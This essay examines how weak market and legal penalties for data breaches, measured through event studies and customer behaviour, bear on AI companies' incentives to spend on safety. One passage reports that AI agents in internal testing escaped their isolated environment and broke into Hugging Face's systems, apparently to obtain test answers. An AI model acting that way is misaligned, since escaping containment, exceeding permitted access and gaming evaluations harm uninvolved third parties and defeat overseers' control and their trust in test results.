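# What weak market penalties for data breaches predict about AI safety incentives

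## What a penalty for failure is meant to do

A data breach is unauthorised access to, or loss of, personal or confidential data that an organisation holds. For example, a thief might copy a retailer's file of card numbers, or an employee might leave an unencrypted laptop on a train. The company usually loses something too. Investors may sell its shares, customers may leave, regulators and courts may make it pay, and insurers may charge it more. Economists and lawyers have studied these losses for two decades, largely because a company that expects to lose money from a breach has a reason to prevent one.

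People now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. An AI failure, in which an AI system causes harm through error, misuse or unintended behaviour, can also cost the company behind it money. Anyone who hopes that AI companies will take care without being legally required to is relying, at least in part, on that cost. Data breaches provide a long record of how much companies have paid for a different kind of software failure, but people disagree about how well that record applies to AI.

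### How breaches became visible

The people whose data is leaked are usually the first to suffer. In 2002 California's legislators were worried about identity theft. Criminals were using stolen social security numbers to open credit card accounts, write bad cheques and buy cars in other people's names. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department had received 1,932 identity-theft cases in 2000, more than twice as many as in 1999.

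Victims of a data breach can protect themselves only if they know about it, and before breach notification laws, a company that lost their data could generally keep quiet. In 2002, thieves took information about thousands of California state employees from the state's Stephen P. Teale Data Center. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) partly attributes the first breach notification law in the United States to that theft. The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), took effect in July 2003. It required businesses operating in California to tell residents when an unauthorised person had acquired their data, "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". It covered only unencrypted data that combined a name with a social security number, a driver's licence number, or an account number plus the code needed to use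 it. A firm that stored the data for someone else had to tell the owner of the data, not the people described in them.

The bill set no security standard, but Skinner (2003), in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, saw it as the first legislative attempt, if only an implicit one, to secure the systems that store personal information. The pressure is indirect, because a company that has to announce its failures must consider how everyone else will respond.

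Other states followed, ending with Alabama in 2018, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. California later tightened its own law. EPIC's *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011) describes an amendment that specified what a notice must contain and added a duty to inform the state Attorney General. In 2025 the legislature replaced the law's vague wording about speed with a 30-day deadline. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, estimates that only about a tenth of California notices from 2020 to 2025 would have met that deadline, among those with both relevant dates on record. Delay matters when measuring penalties because customers and investors can't react to a breach until they know about it.

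Of the 51 jurisdictions in the survey, 36 require a report to the Attorney General or another state agency, and 21 publish the reports in a searchable form. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, has gathered more than 85,000 notifications since 2005, and much of the research on the cost of breaches starts from collections like this one. These collections are incomplete because most states exempt financial institutions that comply with a federal privacy statute, and the federal regulators who receive those institutions' reports do not publish them.

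Notification laws inform the people whose data was exposed. To inform investors as well, the SEC (2023), the US securities regulator, required listed companies to report any cybersecurity incident that they judge to be material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably want to know about it before deciding whether to buy or sell the shares. Companies must report it within four business days of judging it material, on Form 8-K, which they use to announce important events between their regular accounts. The SEC had issued guidance on the subject in 2011 and 2018, but concluded that companies were still disclosing too little.

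The two kinds of rule apply to different events. If a breach exposes a million people but costs the company almost nothing, those people should get a letter, but shareholders may never see a filing. Filings are rare. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* cites a law firm's count of 29 companies that reported a material incident in the two years after the SEC clarified the rule's scope in 2024, compared with 50 that used a voluntary part of the form. The rule may not last. As of June 2026, the SEC's chairman was reviewing it along with other disclosure requirements, and banking groups had asked for its repeal. In the *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* rule, SIFMA and other trade associations object, among other things, that ransomware gangs use the duty to disclose as leverage over their victims.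 Defenders reply that without the rule investors could not price how well a firm manages the risk.

### Four ways to make a firm pay

The most closely watched penalty is a fall in share price. If investors expect a breached company to earn less, its shares lose value, usually within days of the news. Customers can cancel, buy less, or demand better terms. Regulatory action and lawsuits can lead to fines, settlements and damages. Insurers can raise the premium at the next renewal or refuse to renew.

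Fines, settlements and court-ordered damages are legal penalties. A market penalty is the loss a firm suffers because investors, customers, lenders or insurers treat it worse after a failure. The distinction matters for policy because a legislature can directly raise only the legal penalties.

Adding the four amounts together would count some losses twice, because a fall in the share price on the day of the news already reflects investors' guesses about lost customers, future fines and higher insurance premiums. Some costs also fall outside both categories. The breached firm pays investigators, writes to the victims and repairs its systems even if nobody holds the breach against it. Insurance reduces the penalty by paying part of the bill, and it restores the incentive to take care only if insurers charge careless firms more than careful ones.

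### The internalised share

A penalty has to be large enough to make safeguards worth buying. Suppose a safeguard costs $10m a year and cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 5%. If a breach would cost the company $100m in total, the safeguard reduces its expected loss from $10m a year to $5m. A company that considers only its own costs would not buy it, because it would spend $10m a year to save $5m.

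Suppose the breach does $400m of harm in total, of which the company bears $100m. The other $300m falls on people whose identities thieves use, banks that refund fraudulent charges, and others. Halving the risk is then worth $20m a year to society, twice the price of the safeguard. Skipping the safeguard is still the right choice for the company given its own losses, but it leaves society $10m a year worse off.

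A firm's internalised share is the part of the total harm that it pays for itself, which here is a quarter. The company would break even on the safeguard if each breach cost it $200m, an internalised share of one half, so a fine of more than $100m on top of its existing losses would change the decision. Economists state the general rule in terms of marginal costs and benefits, but the logic is the same.

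A firm with a low internalised share can still take some care. In the example, the company would buy the same safeguard if it cost $4m, and would be right to. The low share leads a firm to skip protection that is worth its price to the public but not to the firm.

A small penalty also doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If the breach did only $100m of harm, all of it to the company, declining the $10m safeguard would be the right choice for everyone. Showing that a firm takes too little care requires an estimate of the harm as well as the penalty, and the harm is much harder to measure. A penalty could in principle exceed the harm, because some of a firm's losses are not losses to society. When a customer leaves for a rival, for example, the rival gains the revenue that the breached firm loses.

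The chance of getting caught matters too. If the company loses the $100m only when a breach becomes public, and only half of breaches do, it expects to lose $50m per breach and the safeguard saves it just $2.5m a year. Besides informing victims, notification laws therefore raise the expected penalty without any increase in fines. But they also give firms a reason to look less hard for breaches, or to interpret the duty to report narrowly.

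### Who is harmed, and who can walk away

Whether a firm loses money for causing harm depends a good deal on who suffers it. Counterparty harm is harm to those who deal with the firm, such as customers, who can stop dealing with it. If thieves steal a shopper's card number from a retailer, for example, the shopper can shop elsewhere. Third-party harm is harm to people who have no dealings with the firm. If the thieves instead steal the number from a company that processes the retailer's records, the shopper has no business to withdraw and has probably never heard of the company. Under the original California law, the shopper would have learned of the breach only through the retailer.

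AI failures divide in the same way. Families have sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, alleging that its chatbots contributed to the suicides of young people who used them. The alleged harm is counterparty harm. Leaving the service can't help a user who has died, which shows the limits of the idea, but other users and their parents can still leave.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls Hugging Face an "uninvolved third party". The company had not commissioned the test and could not have avoided the damage by choosing another supplier.

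Market penalties work best when a firm harms those it trades with, because customers who have been hurt, or who fear being next, take their business elsewhere. Third parties have no business to withdraw, so unless customers care on their behalf, the firm pays for their losses mainly when courts or regulators make it. Harm to third parties lowers a firm's share price only to the extent that investors expect someone to make the firm pay for it.

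### From breaches to AI

Data breaches are a natural source of evidence about AI. Breaches and AI failures both involve software that one company builds or runs, and both can harm many people at once. The harm to each victim is often too small to justify suing alone. Buyers also cannot easily judge quality beforehand. A customer has no practical way to inspect a bank's network security, let alone a language model's behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. Finally, there are two decades of data on breaches. LawAI, a research institute, points out that organisations historically had no duty to report most other cyber incidents, which is why there is no similar record for other computer failures.

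AI failures have no equivalent record yet. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena find that three of the four categories in those laws apply only after actual harm. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in, which it disclosed voluntarily. Under a breach notification law, by contrast, a company may have to report the theft of a file of names and social security numbers before anyone has misused it.

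Investors also have little information about AI incidents. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) examined 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings made since November 2022 and found that they dealt almost entirely with commercial matters such as licensing deals. It proposes a dedicated 8-K item for AI incidents, modelled on the cybersecurity rule. Without a common duty to disclose, candour can put a company at a disadvantage. Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* (2025) warns that a company that reveals misuse of its product risks its valuation and reputation "while its silent competitors go unpunished".

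The argument from data breaches to AI is mainly about voluntary safety spending by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Voluntary safety spending means the money, staff and computing power they devote to safety, and the delays they accept for it, without a legal requirement. The argument has four premises.

1. The penalties for a data breach are small for the firm that suffers it.
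2. Those penalties are smaller than the harm, so firms take too little care.
3. Investors, customers, courts and insurers would punish AI failures no more heavily than breaches.
4. Developers' voluntary safety spending depends on such penalties.

If all four hold, developers will spend less on safety than the harm at stake would justify, unless something other than the expected penalty makes them spend more. But each can fail separately. Penalties might be small because breaches do little damage, in which case firms' modest precautions are about right. "No more heavily" should be measured by the share of the harm that the developer pays for, because that share determines whether it buys enough protection. If an AI failure costs its developer $1bn and does $40bn of harm, the penalty is ten times the one in the breach example, but the developer's share of the harm has fallen from 25% to 2.5%.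 The link between penalties and spending could also be weak if some developers invest in safety because their founders and staff believe in it, or because customers want reliable products. Weak penalties would then predict less about safety spending than they seem to.

Notification laws led to lawsuits, which created a market for cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this insurance helped companies to cover their costs without making their systems much more secure. They expect liability for AI to have the same effect, and instead want regulators to require audits, tests and incident reports beforehand. *Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, however, argues that breaches became expensive enough to create a large security industry, and that AI safety could grow in the same way. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the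 law professor Ryan Calo likewise expects negligence suits to push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as he thinks they have done in computer security.

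## Share prices after a data breach

Share prices offer the quickest test of the first premise, that the penalties for a breach are small for the firm. Listed shares trade every working day, so researchers can see within days of the news how much less investors think the company is worth. The fall in share price includes the fines that investors expect, so it measures more than the market penalty. It is also hard to interpret, because share prices change every day for reasons unrelated to breaches. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how to separate the effect of a breach from these other changes.

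### How an event study works

The standard method is the event study, which economists have used since the late 1960s to measure how investors respond to news such as earnings reports and stock splits. It assumes that prices quickly reflect new public information. If they do, the price change around an announcement, minus the change that would have happened anyway, is investors' estimate of how much the news changes the company's value.

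To estimate what would have happened anyway, researchers look at a stretch of trading days before the announcement, called the estimation window, and work out how the share normally moves with the market. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Breach Announcements on Company Value in European Markets*, used 120 days ending just before the event. Others leave a gap of two or three months, so that early rumours can't distort the picture of normal trading. The simplest version is the market model:

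share's return = α + β × market's return + error

Beta (β) is the share's sensitivity to the market. A share with a beta of 1.2 tends to move 1.2% when the market moves 1%. Alpha (α) is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and the error is the part of the return that the model doesn't account for. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return the model predicts.

Suppose a company worth $20bn announces a breach, and its shares fall 2.0% on a day when the market falls 0.5%. With a beta of 1.2 and no drift, the model predicts a fall of 0.6%. The abnormal return is therefore -1.4%, or a loss of $280m. The raw price fall would imply a loss of $400m.

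Some investors may hear the news early and others may take a day to respond, so researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days, most often from the day before the announcement to the day after. The sum is the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. If the same company had abnormal returns of +0.1% the day before, -1.4% on the day of the announcement and -0.2% the day after, its CAR would be -1.5%.

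The last step is to check whether chance could explain the result. Suppose the company's shares typically stray from the model's prediction by 1.5% a day. The typical error grows with the square root of time, so over three days it is about 2.6%. A CAR of -1.5% is well within that range, so we can't tell from this one case whether investors cared about the breach. Averaging across 100 such companies reduces the typical error to 0.26%, so an average CAR of -1.0% would be almost four times the error. That ratio is the t-statistic. By convention, a t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20.

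The calculation assumes that the 100 errors are independent and that the shares are no more volatile than usual when the news breaks, but either assumption could be wrong.

Many researchers replace the market model with the three-factor model, which also accounts for how small companies' shares tend to move together, as do the shares of companies priced low relative to their accounting value. Ford and colleagues cite several breach studies in which a more elaborate model made little difference.

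### The first estimates

Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou published the first event study of security breaches in 2003. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, reports in its review of earlier work that the study found highly significant losses when someone had gained unauthorised access to confidential data, and no significant losses otherwise. This difference is plausible because a company can quickly restore a crashed website but can't take back customer records that thieves have copied.

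Other early estimates were large. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) notes that Garg, Curtis and Halper (2003) estimated a fall of 2.7% within a day and 4.7% over three days. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found a loss of 2.1% within two days.

In 2011, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou still found significant losses on average over a three-day window, but the losses were significantly smaller for breaches after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than for those before. They put this down to a change in investors' attitudes to breaches.

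### What investors learn from a breach

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, modeled why a breach might cost shareholders more than the cleanup itself, and tested the model on US companies. Many of the details are in their earlier working paper, *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (2018).

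In the model, a firm chooses how likely a successful attack is. Call that probability p, and call the firm's loss from an attack C. Keeping p low costs money, and each further reduction costs more than the last. Kamiya and colleagues capture this by setting the cost of protection at A/p, where A is a constant smaller than C. The firm then tries to make the sum of its expected loss and its protection bill as small as possible:

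p × C + A/p

The sum is smallest when p = √(A/C). If A is $1m and C is $100m, the firm spends $10m a year on protection and accepts a 10% chance of an attack. If an attack would cost it $400m instead, it spends $20m and accepts a 5% chance. So a firm that bears $100m of a $400m harm, an internalised share of a quarter, runs twice the risk it would if it bore the full amount.

The model also predicts when an attack should hurt a firm beyond its direct costs. If everybody already knew the odds of a successful attack, the firm pays only for the clean-up. Its customers have no new reason to leave, because the risk of dealing with it is the same as before. But if customers learn from the attack that the firm's defences were worse than they had thought, they buy less, and the firm loses more than the clean-up costs. If its managers learn the same thing, they spend more on protection.

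To test this, Kamiya and colleagues started with 6,328 incidents that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse had recorded from 2005 to 2017. They kept only the 307 attacks, on 224 listed companies, in which outsiders had exposed personal information. Their event study used the 165 of these that had a news report they could date and no merger, earnings announcement or similar news within a day of that report.

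The average CAR over three days was -0.84%, and the median was -0.52%. In the 118 attacks that exposed financial information, such as card numbers or social security numbers, the average was -1.09%. The study's estimate of a 1.1% loss applies only to these attacks. In the other 47, the average was -0.23%, which was not significant. The difference between the two groups is less certain than it looks, because it isn't significant in a simple comparison. When Kamiya and colleagues control for year and industry, the difference becomes significant and widens to 1.8 percentage points.

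In a 2020 presentation of the results, Kamiya and colleagues compared the fall in market value after 75 attacks with the out-of-pocket costs that the firms had reported for investigation, repair, lawsuits and regulatory penalties. The firms lost $104bn in market value, and these costs accounted for only about $1.1bn, or 1%, of the loss.

That percentage is almost certainly too high. The 75 attacks were all followed by a fall in the share price or by further news, so the total includes falls that had nothing to do with the attack. For a company of the sample's average size, $59bn, an unrelated 1% drop that week adds $590m to the supposed cost of the breach. Also, only 21 of the 75 attacks had any cost data, and the calculation treats the rest as having cost nothing. Among those 21, out-of-pocket costs come to about 7% of the loss.

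The retailer Target offers a check because its costs are well documented. In late 2013, hackers stole the personal information of almost 70 million of its customers. Its shares fell 2.2% on the day it announced the breach, reducing its market value by $890m. It later reported $292m of breach-related expenses and spent another $100m on upgrading its systems. The loss in market value was a little over twice these direct costs, far less than a hundred times. The model predicts a loss larger than the direct costs if a breach reveals something new about a firm. Slower sales growth at attacked firms is also consistent with this explanation.

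Kamiya and colleagues also found that the shares of other firms in the same industry fell by 0.37% over three days. Investors apparently learned something from the attack about the whole industry's defences.

### Larger samples, smaller losses

In "Much ado about nothing", Richardson, Smith and Watson (2019) studied 827 disclosures by 417 US companies and found an average share-price loss of less than 0.3%. Ford and colleagues suggest that the benchmark could explain why this loss is so much smaller than those found in early studies. Richardson and his co-authors compared each breached company with a similar company that had not had a breach, whereas most researchers use a market index. Kannan, Rees and Sridhar (2007) also used comparison companies and found no significant loss.

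Kamiya and colleagues measured a fall in rivals' shares, so the choice of benchmark could affect the size of the measured loss. If a breached firm's shares fall 0.8% and its closest rivals' shares fall 0.4% on the same news, the firm's loss relative to those rivals is only 0.4%. Its shareholders have still lost the full 0.8%, but only the 0.4% difference gives the firm a reason to be more careful than its competitors, because its shares would have fallen by the other 0.4% even if the hackers had broken into a rival.

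*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) used an ordinary benchmark and also found small losses. Across 776 news reports of cyber-attacks on US listed companies from 2012 to 2022, the average three-day CAR was -0.30%. The average loss was 0.41% when the news appeared in national or global media, and a statistically insignificant 0.05% when it appeared only in local or minor outlets. Wide coverage may frighten investors, or big outlets may pick the worst attacks, in which case coverage is a sign of severity and not a cause of the loss.

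Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali multiply their average loss of 0.30% by the firms' average market value, $206bn, to get a loss of $619m per attack. This figure is misleading because the percentage comes mostly from the smaller companies, while the largest companies dominate the average market value. Among the widely reported attacks, the smaller half of the companies lost 0.79% and the larger half lost an insignificant 0.06%.

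Researchers also disagree about whether investors punish repeat attacks more than first ones. Kamiya and colleagues found that a second attack within a year cost firms 2.5 percentage points more than a first one. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found the opposite, with first-time attacks costing 0.79% and later ones 0.14%. The two results may be compatible. Two attacks within a year suggest that a firm can't fix its problems, while many of the repeat cases among the 776 reports may be large companies that are constantly in the news.

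The findings on whether careful firms lose less are harder to reconcile, and they matter more for incentives. Kamiya and colleagues found that firms whose boards explicitly monitored risk lost four percentage points less than firms whose boards didn't. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that firms with stronger data-privacy policies lost about 1.5 points more, perhaps because investors had trusted them. If the second pattern holds generally, a good reputation for security makes a breach more expensive, though it might still pay off by making a breach less likely.

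Gordon, Loeb and Zhou found that investors reacted less to breaches after 2001, but this decline doesn't seem to have continued. Kamiya and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.37% up to mid-2011 and 0.65% afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. Maréchal and colleagues found no trend between 2012 and 2022. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found slightly larger losses after June 2015, when the US government's Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of 22 million records, although they had only 81 earlier reports for comparison.

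Publication bias may explain why larger samples tend to show smaller losses. Journals prefer significant results, and a small study can reach significance only if it finds a large effect. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's data, CARs typically differ from their average by 3.8 percentage points. At that spread, the average loss must be about 1.05% to be significant at the 5% level in a study of 50 breaches, but only 0.27% in a study of 776. If the true loss were 0.3%, a study of 50 breaches could find a significant loss only by overestimating it more than three times over.

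Ford and colleagues cite a review in which 76% of studies found a significant effect. A 2022 meta-analysis of 63 studies, covering 20,936 breach announcements, found that the announcements were associated with a significant drop in share prices. The size of the drop varied with the type of breach, its date, the country and the size of the firm. Pooling solves the problem of small samples, but the pooled average will still overstate the drop if studies that found no effect are missing.

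### Could the average be chance?

The most serious challenge to these results concerns the significance test. Maréchal and colleagues started with 106,248 news headlines about cybercrime and narrowed them down with keywords, a language model and a check by hand. After they dropped very small companies and incidents with missing data, 167 incidents at 73 North American firms between 2012 and 2022 remained.

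The shares fell by an average of 0.89% over three days, before any adjustment for the market. With the three-factor model, Maréchal and colleagues get an average of -0.74%, very close to the -0.77% that Kamiya and colleagues get from the same model. But Maréchal and colleagues doubt that the fall can be distinguished from chance, and they make two corrections to the usual test.

One is for clustering. Suppose ten technology companies report breaches in the same week, and technology shares happen to fall that week for some other reason. An ordinary test counts ten separate pieces of evidence, when there is really closer to one. The correction makes the estimated error in the average larger, multiplying it by

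√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of firms and r is the average correlation between the parts of their returns that the model can't explain. Even a tiny correlation adds up. Maréchal and colleagues found an average r of just 0.012, but with the 48 firms for which they ran the full set of tests, the error grows by a quarter.

The other correction is for event-induced variance, the extra volatility that news causes in share prices. A share that normally moves 1.5% a day might move 3% on a day with important news of any kind. A 3% fall is ordinary on such a day, but a test based on the share's volatility in quiet months will treat it as rare. The corrected test instead uses the spread of returns across firms around the announcements. It also scales each return by the share's usual volatility, so a given fall counts for more in a stable share than in a volatile one.

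The two corrections together make a large difference. In the 126 incidents at those 48 firms, the average CAR was -0.84%, with an uncorrected t-statistic of -2.58, which is clearly significant. Correcting for clustering brings the t-statistic to -2.10, still significant at the 5% level. Correcting for the extra volatility as well brings it to -1.23, which is not significant. The last two numbers imply that the breached companies' shares were about 1.7 times as volatile as usual around the news. In the full set of 167 incidents, the t-statistic was only -1.86 before the corrections and -0.70 after both.

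Maréchal and colleagues conclude that the significance claimed in earlier work doesn't hold up, pointing out that neither Campbell and co-authors nor Gordon and co-authors made these corrections. That is a fair reason for doubt, but they re-tested only their own incidents. The clustering correction may also be too harsh here, because it is meant for events that share a date and these incidents are spread over most of a decade. Without it, however, the t-statistic would be about -1.5, which is still not significant.

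Other results give some reason to think that the fall is real. Besides a significant average loss, Kamiya and colleagues found a significant median loss, using a test that ranks the returns and so doesn't depend on the shares' earlier volatility. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's t-statistic of -2.22 is based on the spread of returns around the announcements, so it partly accounts for extra volatility, though not for clustering. A result that isn't significant also doesn't rule out an effect. With a t-statistic of -1.23, an average loss of 0.84% is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2% to a small gain.

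Maréchal and colleagues then split the incidents by type. Data breaches had an average loss of 1.3%, while ransomware, hijacked social media accounts and other incidents had no significant effect. The data breach result is significant at the 10% level in the full sample and at the 5% level in the smaller one. On its own, this would be weak evidence. They tested eleven types of incident, so about one should pass the 10% threshold by chance, and they used an ordinary regression instead of the corrected test they had used for the overall average. But Campbell and co-authors had found in 2003 that the effect depended on whether confidential data was involved, and Kamiya and colleagues had found something similar for financial data. Three teams studying different incidents are unlikely to have found such similar patterns by chance.

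The average loss of 5.2% for health companies is much less certain. It isn't statistically significant, and judging by the dollar totals, it comes from only about ten incidents. When Maréchal and colleagues used another method, they found a positive effect for health companies in general and a loss of 7.1% for those with data breaches in particular, significant only at the 10% level. Ten or so incidents are too few to establish that health companies lose more, though a larger loss would not be surprising, since medical records are sensitive and US law protects them strictly.

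### What three days can miss

A three-day window misses part of the loss if insider selling lowers the share price before the window opens. Ford and colleagues cite Lin and co-authors (2020), who found evidence of insider trading ahead of breach announcements. Kamiya and colleagues looked for leaks at 67 firms for which they knew the date the attack was discovered. The first news report came an average of 16 days after discovery, and the shares did not fall significantly in that time. So leaks probably don't move much of the average loss outside the window, even if a few insiders profit from them.

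Attacks that never become public leave a bigger gap in the evidence. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) studied how far firms withhold news of attacks, and managers have a motive to do so. If they hide the attacks that would hurt the share price most, the known cases are the milder ones, and the averages understate how strongly investors would respond to full disclosure. But secrecy also weakens the incentive to prevent breaches, because a firm that successfully hides one loses nothing on the stock market.

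Kamiya and colleagues reduced this problem by using only breaches that firms have a legal duty to report. They also searched news archives for 2012 and found 18 attacks, 17 of which were already in their database. The other had not exposed personal information. This shows that the database covers the attacks journalists knew about, but a news search can't detect attacks that firms kept secret.

Price changes beyond the three-day window are the hardest to measure. If investors overreact at first, the price should recover. Corbet, using an international sample, found a fall of 0.25% on the day after an attack that reversed within about two weeks. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's data, the average loss is no longer statistically significant over 11 or 21 days. This is weak evidence of a recovery, because the estimated loss over 11 days, 0.39%, is slightly larger than the loss over three and loses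 significance because more days add more noise. Kamiya and colleagues found that an average loss of 1.1% remained over 11 days, and Maréchal and colleagues found no rebound in the days after an incident.

Some researchers find much bigger losses over longer periods. Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018) estimated that breached firms did 3.5% worse than their benchmark over a year. Mutallimov and colleagues cite another estimate of 15% to 18%. The D&O Diary, a blog about the liability of company directors, describes another study that found lasting underperformance.

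These estimates are fragile. If a share strays from its benchmark by 1.5% on a typical day, it strays by about 24% over a year, so even an average over 100 firms has a typical error of 2.4 percentage points. A loss of 3.5% is only about one and a half times that error. Small mistakes in the benchmark also add up, so a model that is wrong by 0.02% a day is wrong by 5% after a year. Maréchal and colleagues had this problem even over a few days, because the shares in their sample were already rising faster than the model predicted before the incidents. They suspect this was because many of the firms were fast-growing technology companies.

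Because of these difficulties, Mutallimov and colleagues use companies' accounts instead of share prices. Accounts show the costs that followed a breach rather than investors' expectations of them.

### A small average with a heavy tail

Losses vary widely around the average of around 1%. In Kamiya and colleagues' sample, the median loss was well below the average, so a minority of large losses raises the average. Among Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's 776 reports, individual CARs ranged from -28% to +33%. An attack presumably doesn't make a company a third more valuable, so some of this range reflects unrelated news, but the attacks did cause some of the large losses.

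The best-known case is Equifax, a credit reporting agency that holds financial records on most American adults. In 2017 it announced that hackers had obtained the personal information of 143 million people. Two months later its share price was almost a quarter lower than before the attack, according to Kamiya and colleagues. Some of that fall may have other causes, since it is a raw change over two months rather than an abnormal return over three days, but it is still far larger than the usual fall after a breach. Equifax's chief executive resigned, and the company later agreed to a large settlement.

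An average can hide a single case like this. If 99 firms each lose 0.75% and one loses 25%, the average loss is about 1%.

Rare disasters also make the average unreliable. In their European study, Ford and colleagues examined 45 breach announcements between 2017 and 2019. They excluded Travelex, a currency exchange business, as an outlier. Its CAR was -75% over three days, and it later went into administration, blaming both the attack and the pandemic. The other 44 announcements had an average CAR slightly above zero. Including Travelex would have changed the average to a loss of about 1.6%, which is larger than most American studies find. Either choice is defensible, because the pandemic may have contributed to the collapse. But a sample with no disaster in it will understate the expected loss, while a small sample with one will overstate it.

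With these qualifications, the first premise holds for share prices. When a listed company announces a data breach, it loses around 1% of its market value or less on average, and perhaps a little more when the thieves have taken financial data. Most firms lose less than the average, but a few lose a quarter of their value or more. The evidence comes mainly from large American companies and excludes private companies, which have no share price.

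A 1% loss is small relative to the firm, but for a company worth $20bn it is $200m. The company's decisions should depend on that figure multiplied by the chance of a breach. In Kamiya and colleagues' data, a listed firm had a 0.47% chance in any given year of suffering a reported attack that exposed personal information, which makes the expected loss a little under $1m a year. The true figure for a company of this size is higher, because hackers succeed more often against large firms and because the data leave out accidental leaks, but even at ten times the odds it is less than $10m. Firms already buy protection, and this estimate covers only the loss that remains, so it doesn't show what their existing protection is worth. It does limit how much share value the company could gain by buying more, since even perfect security could only eliminate the remaining loss.

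## Customers, sales and direct costs after a data breach

Sales figures and direct costs provide a different way to test the first premise than share prices do. If many customers left after a breach, it could be expensive even for a company whose share price had barely moved.

### Do customers leave?

Company accounts suggest that some breached companies lose business. Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018), in *Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches*, found that deposits at breached banks fell significantly in the long run, as did sales at other breached companies. This fits the 3.5% shortfall in share returns they measured over a year. Kamiya and colleagues estimated that an attack reduced annual sales growth by 3.2 percentage points, according to NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* (2018). For a company with $20bn of sales, that is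 $640m of lost revenue, or $64m of lost profit if the company keeps ten cents of each extra dollar of sales. But Richardson, Smith and Watson, who had a larger sample, found little or no effect on sales.

Company accounts also can't show why sales fell. In *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (CISA, 2020), the US government's cybersecurity agency raises the possibility that a breach is one symptom of bad management that would have driven customers away anyway. Researchers can better identify the cause by following individual customers.

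*The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) studied a retailer that had lost the data of some of its customers but not others. It compared the change in spending between the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if the victims' monthly spending fell from $100 to $85 while the other customers' fell from $100 to $95, the method would attribute a fall of $10 to the breach. The victims cut their spending significantly, but they also moved to the retailer's other sales channels, which the thieves had not reached. The most loyal customers reacted least. The method can miss part of the damage because customers whose data was safe also heard the news. In the example, it would leave out the $5 fall in their spending even if the breach caused it.

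Turjeman and Feinberg (2024), in *When the Data Are Out*, studied a breach at a dating site for people seeking affairs, where a strong reaction seems likely because exposure could end a marriage. Everyone on the site knew about the breach, so the researchers had no unaffected group to compare them with. Instead, they matched people who had joined in a given period with people who had joined earlier, to account for how use of a site changes the longer someone is a member. After the announcement, users searched and messaged less, and many more deleted their photos. By the third week, there were signs that behaviour was returning to normal.

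*Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) found that digital payments on a food delivery platform in India fell by 9% relative to cash payments immediately after a breach. The gap had disappeared three months later. Few customers left, and breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects. Agarwal explains that users were just being more careful with their data and had not given up on the app.

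The pattern also holds for one of the largest breaches on record, in which a hospitality company exposed more than 380 million customer records. Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* reports that the company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered.

These customers responded mostly by reducing their own exposure. They paid in cash, deleted photos or bought through another channel, so the company kept most of their business. Two months of lower revenue is a much smaller loss than a customer who never comes back.

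Health care may be an exception. Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers* describes work by Ke, Wang and Foutz, who used location data to track where patients went after a breach and found that some changed providers. *Valuing Companies' Data Safety*, a master's thesis by Ferrari, examined 177 US breaches and found that quarterly sales suffered in finance and medicine but could rise in other industries. The thesis is weak evidence because quarterly sales often change for seasonal reasons, but it is consistent with the falling deposits that Lending and colleagues found at banks. Customers probably care more when the data is about their health or their savings.

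### Why customers stay

More customers say they will leave after a breach than actually do. SecurityWeek's *Data Breaches Can Lead to Customer Drop-Off, Survey Finds* reports a Javelin Strategy & Research survey in which 33% of breach victims said they would shop elsewhere if their favourite retailer had a breach, and 30% of patients said they would find another provider. The studies of actual behaviour did not find retailers losing anywhere near a third of their customers.

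One reason customers stay after a breach is that leaving can be a lot of work. Someone who changes banks has to redirect a salary and a dozen regular payments, and someone who leaves a social network loses contact with the people on it. Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* warns companies not to mistake continued use for restored trust, because it may only reflect the difficulty of switching. If so, customers' reactions alone may be too weak to punish careless handling of data.

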